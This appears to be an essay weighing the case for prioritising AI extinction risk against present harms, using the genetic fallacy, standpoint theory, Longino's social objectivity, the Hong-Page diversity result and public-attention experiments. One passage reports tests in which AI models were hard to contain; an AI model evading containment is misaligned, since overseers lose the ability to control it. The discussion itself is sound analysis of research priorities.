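The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim only by its origin. The Blog of the APA's *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) discusses an argument against smoking bans based on their history in Nazi Germany. The argument fails because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Similarly, superintelligence could be dangerous even if, as Crawford suggested, affluent white men first feared it because little else threatened them.

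An idea's origin matters more when there is little independent evidence for the idea. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, uses the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who said he had seen the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Nobody needs to trust the dream now, because experiments have confirmed the structure. Before those experiments, a chemist would have been right to ask how Kekulé got the idea.

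A debunking argument uses a belief's origin to undermine the reasons for holding it. The best ones show that people would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Suppose other evidence puts the chance that a danger is real at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and we then learn that a certain researcher worries about it. The new odds are

old odds × (chance of worrying if the danger is real ÷ chance of worrying if it isn't).

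Suppose the other evidence puts the chance that a danger is real at 20%, and a researcher worries about it. If she would worry 80% of the time when such a danger was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, her worry raises the chance to 50%. If she would worry 80% of the time either way, her worry isn't evidence and the chance stays at 20%. Debunking her belief therefore leaves us with the other evidence, but doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

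Reasoning about where a belief came from can also support the belief. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes arguments that start from the best explanation for why people believe something and conclude that the belief is probably true.

### Which beliefs about AI can critics debunk?

To discredit the fear of an AI catastrophe by its origin, critics need to find a cause that would have produced the fear even if AI were harmless. Being an affluent white man is an unlikely cause, since such men on average rate most hazards low. Selection is a more plausible one, because AI safety attracts people who are already worried. The leaders surveyed at the February 2026 conference might have given a high estimate even if the true risk were tiny, so their median is weak evidence, whatever their sex or race.

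Evidence from AI systems themselves is harder to debunk. Axios reported that models at Anthropic and OpenAI have been difficult to contain in tests. If that is true, the most likely reason is something about the models. Employees who saw those results had money and careers at stake in their companies' success, so their alarm is more informative than that of people who joined a field because they were afraid.

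Debunking arguments work best against developers' lack of concern about present harms. A man who has never been refused a loan would notice nothing wrong with lending software whether it was fair or biased, so his lack of concern is no evidence that it is fair. Joy Buolamwini, however, had to put on a white mask before face detection software would detect her, which she wouldn't have needed to do if the software had worked. Her experience was good evidence of a fault, though it couldn't show how common the fault was or how it compared with other dangers.

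The same test applies to critics. Someone who has built a career studying discrimination may rank it first whatever the facts are, just as a safety researcher may rank loss of control first.

Pointing out the genetic fallacy also answers only part of the claim that demographic makeup narrows which threats get studied. A field could study only real threats and still miss others. A safety researcher who says that loss of control is dangerous no matter who noticed it has defended studying that threat, but hasn't shown that the field has found all the others.

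### Do people on the receiving end know more?

Standpoint theory gives a reason to expect gaps in the list of priorities. In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) calls the theory's central idea the "inversion thesis", which holds that people whom a society marginalises may know some things better than privileged people because of what they experience and how they understand it. Sandra Harding and other feminist scholars wanted research to begin from women's lives, particularly their experience of caring work, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*.

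Suppose an employer uses software to set a cleaner's shifts. Her manager sees a lower wage bill, while she sees that the software has split her day into two shifts with four unpaid hours between them. To keep her job, she also has to understand what the manager wants, but the manager can do well without understanding her life.

In *Standpoint Theory*, Wylie and Sismondo describe two main criticisms of the theory. One is that it treats all members of an oppressed group as if they were alike. Raters in the DICES study disagreed about chatbot safety even within their own racial groups, which shows why that would be a mistake. The other criticism is that the theory overstates the advantages of being oppressed.

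Tilton (2024) replies in *That's Above My Paygrade* that standpoint theorists don't believe marginalised people automatically know better. That belief couldn't explain why some marginalised people accept the ideas that keep them down. Standpoint theorists commonly say people have to achieve a standpoint by working out how their society produces their situation. This fits the survey by Jakesch and others, in which political liberals, rather than people who had experienced discrimination, were the most likely to put fairness first.

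The modest version is more believable, but it gives less support to demographic hiring as a remedy. A Black engineer would not automatically know how tenant-screening software treats poor families, and a white engineer could learn a good deal about it from a tenants' union.

Another objection is that if everyone's view is partial, nobody seems to have the neutral position needed to call one view better than another. Philosophers call this the bias paradox. It is less of a problem if researchers treat experience as a source of suspicions to test, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. People who had never shared Buolamwini's experience could still check the reported error rates. The theory is harder to apply to loss of control, since nobody has yet lived under an AI system that humanity could not switch off.

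### Longino's case for varied critics

The philosopher Helen Longino treats objectivity as a property of the scientific community rather than of any one person's position. Her *How Values Can Be Good for Science* discusses how social values can enter scientific reasoning if researchers aren't vigilant. They often enter through background assumptions, which connect evidence to a conclusion and which people rarely notice when all their colleagues share them. For example, developers who tested language models for open racism assumed that a prejudiced model would insult people openly, but linguists who knew about prejudice against dialects had reason to doubt that.

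Variety isn't enough for Longino. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists four conditions for criticism to improve a community's knowledge:

- The community has established places for criticism.
- Critics appeal to standards that everyone shares.
- The community responds to what critics say.
- Qualified people have equal intellectual authority.

AI safety does well on the first condition, because its members argue constantly on public forums. It does worse on the fourth, because the Alignment Forum admits people only after existing members trust them. Safety and ethics researchers also rarely write papers together, which makes it easier for each field to ignore the other's objections.

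One objection to including more critics is that some are badly wrong. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001) considers Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who gave a platform to scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS, with potentially disastrous consequences for treatment. Longino can reply that critics must meet shared standards of evidence. But the people who decide which critics qualify will usually be those already in charge. In the 2000s, most AI researchers would have excluded Yudkowsky, whose warning many of them now take seriously.

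Longino's argument depends on people having different assumptions. Recruiting more women, or more researchers from Africa, might bring in different assumptions, but recruiting lawyers, nurses and sociologists of any background might too. A group of women who all studied machine learning at Stanford might not.

### Can a varied group beat an able one?

Many advocates of diversity cite a mathematical result from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their simulation arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver was a short program with three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the solution one place ahead and moved there if the value was higher, then checked four places ahead, then 11, and continued until none of its steps led to a higher value.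 The next member of the group then took over from there. The group stopped when no member could improve on the solution.

Step sizes from 1 to 12 gave 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible problem solvers. Hong and Page compared groups of the best individual solvers with groups of solvers picked at random. The table shows average scores over 50 trials.

| | Best individuals | Random individuals |
|---|---|---|
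| Groups of 10, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| Groups of 20, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| Groups of 10, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups won because the best individuals took similar steps and got stuck in the same places. But the random members were also nearly as able as the best ones. In one typical run, the ten best averaged 87.1 on their own and the ten random ones averaged 85.6, so the random groups had to make up for only a small difference in ability through variety.

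Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that:

- no problem solver ever moves to a worse solution;
- none can find the best solution from every starting point;
- at every solution except the best, at least one of them can find an improvement;
- one of them is better on average than all the others.

Under these assumptions, a large enough group picked at random will do better than a group of the same size made up of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

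The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this result (Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, 2014). Her explanation of the proof uses six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group containing all six, who together always find the best solution. A second group is formed by throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 results. These will all be copies of the best problem solver, and 50 copies get stuck wherever one does. The assumptions therefore guarantee that the first group wins, because it contains everybody and the second is effectively one individual. Employers can't hire 50 clones of an applicant, so Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. She also found a counterexample to the original statement, though ruling out ties between solutions repairs it.

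Thompson's criticism of the simulation has held up less well. She attributed the random groups' success to randomness rather than diversity, because groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse. Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) and found that random groups won 97.6% of the time. Groups chosen to cover as many different step sizes as possible did even better, which suggests that variety was the cause.

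However, Grim and colleagues also found that the "best" individuals were just lucky, because the solutions' values were random and doing well on one problem didn't help on the next. When they gave neighbouring solutions similar values, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of the best individuals usually won under the original rules. Larger groups and a wider choice of methods favoured diversity again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that such models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

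Hong and Page studied "functional diversity", meaning differences in how people represent and solve problems, rather than differences in sex or race. They thought it plausible that race, gender and age influence how people approach problems, but warned that demographically mixed groups often have more conflict and less trust. Anyone who cites their result to argue for hiring more women in AI safety would need separate evidence that women in the field approach problems differently from men. The interests of MATS applicants are only slight evidence of this.

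The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which solutions are better. People who disagree about whether biased lending or human extinction deserves more money don't meet that assumption, so even a perfect version of the theorem couldn't settle their dispute.

### The argument from scale

The main argument for putting extinction first is that it would be far worse than any other harm. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compares superintelligence to an approaching asteroid. He lists bias, surveillance, unemployment and many other present dangers, and supports more work on all of them. But he thinks keeping quiet about superintelligence to avoid distracting from them would be like ignoring an asteroid to avoid distracting from climate change.

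Geoffrey Hinton has made a similar comparison, but he has also given a milder reason for his choice of subject. In PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*, he said that many other people already talked about bias and discrimination, and that he wanted to talk about AI taking control. Dividing the work this way is easier to defend than ranking the threats.

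Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so even a 1% chance of it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of an AI doomsday, defends the underlying principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

A project's value depends on how much it reduces a danger as well as on how large the danger is. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average (8 billion ÷ 1 million). If it lowered the chance by one in a billion, it would save eight. A project that fixed a faulty medical algorithm and saved 500 lives would fall between the two. Nobody can measure such tiny changes in the risk of extinction, so people who accept the argument from scale can still disagree about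 what to fund.

The logic of this argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but the estimates it relies on can be biased. People have to guess how likely extinction is and how much their work would help, and they may guess whatever suits their careers or their friends.

### Who counts as endangered?

Some critics reject the guesses about how likely extinction is. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by rogue AI extremely unlikely and gives priority to preventing the suffering that existing systems can cause. Others object to how the argument defines danger. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told Fortune (2023) that it was a "privilege" for Hinton to be able to skip past discrimination, hateful language and nonconsensual pornography.

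*Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a broader objection from Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. She argues that some warnings about existential risk imply that a danger isn't big enough to care about until it reaches the most privileged people, even though low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and others are already at risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly criticises wealthy countries for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and points to the damage misinformation has already done in Kenya.

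Whittaker's objection is a good one against anyone who reserves the word "catastrophe" for events that would reach the rich. It is less effective against the argument from scale, which counts every death equally. Extinction would kill the people she lists too, and a million deaths among the world's poorest would count as much as a million in California. Someone who takes that argument seriously should therefore care about AI harms that kill many people in one region, even if everyone else is safe.

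Harms other than death are harder to compare by arithmetic, because people don't agree on how to weigh a lost home or a lost election against a small chance of extinction. A catastrophe could also be gradual. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harm to society. If that is right, some research classified as ethics is also research on catastrophe.

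The field's makeup raises a different problem when a disagreement is about values. Researchers can use better evidence to correct a mistaken probability, but not to settle how much a lost home matters. If a small and unusual group decides that for everyone, other people can object that nobody asked them, even if the group's judgment is reasonable. Hiring researchers from more backgrounds would help only a little, since researchers would still be an unusual group. Asking the public would be more direct, though the public could be wrong about the facts.

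### Does attention to one threat cost another?

Whether the ranking matters in practice depends partly on whether concern about extinction draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 members of the public, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

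Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

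One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The evidence therefore favours Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion, at least for a single reading of a few headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect.

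The main ratings also let people express great concern about everything. A foundation with $10 million can't do that, because money it gives to research on loss of control can't also go to research on hiring software. Legislators' hearings and universities' doctoral places are limited too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against a simple form of the distraction claim but leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas.

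Conference papers don't clearly show that safety research has held back ethics research, but ethics might have grown faster without the competition. Funding is just as hard to interpret. Dustin Moskovitz's grants for AI safety took nothing from research on discrimination if he would otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets. But a government institute that moved staff from testing for bias to testing for biological weapons would have reduced its work on discrimination.

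To measure how much AI safety takes away from work on present harms, researchers could check whether funders and agencies that took up AI safety cut that work more than similar ones that didn't. They could also ask new safety researchers what they would have done instead. Someone who gave up a doctorate on biased lending was lost to the study of discrimination, unlike someone who left a job making chatbots faster.
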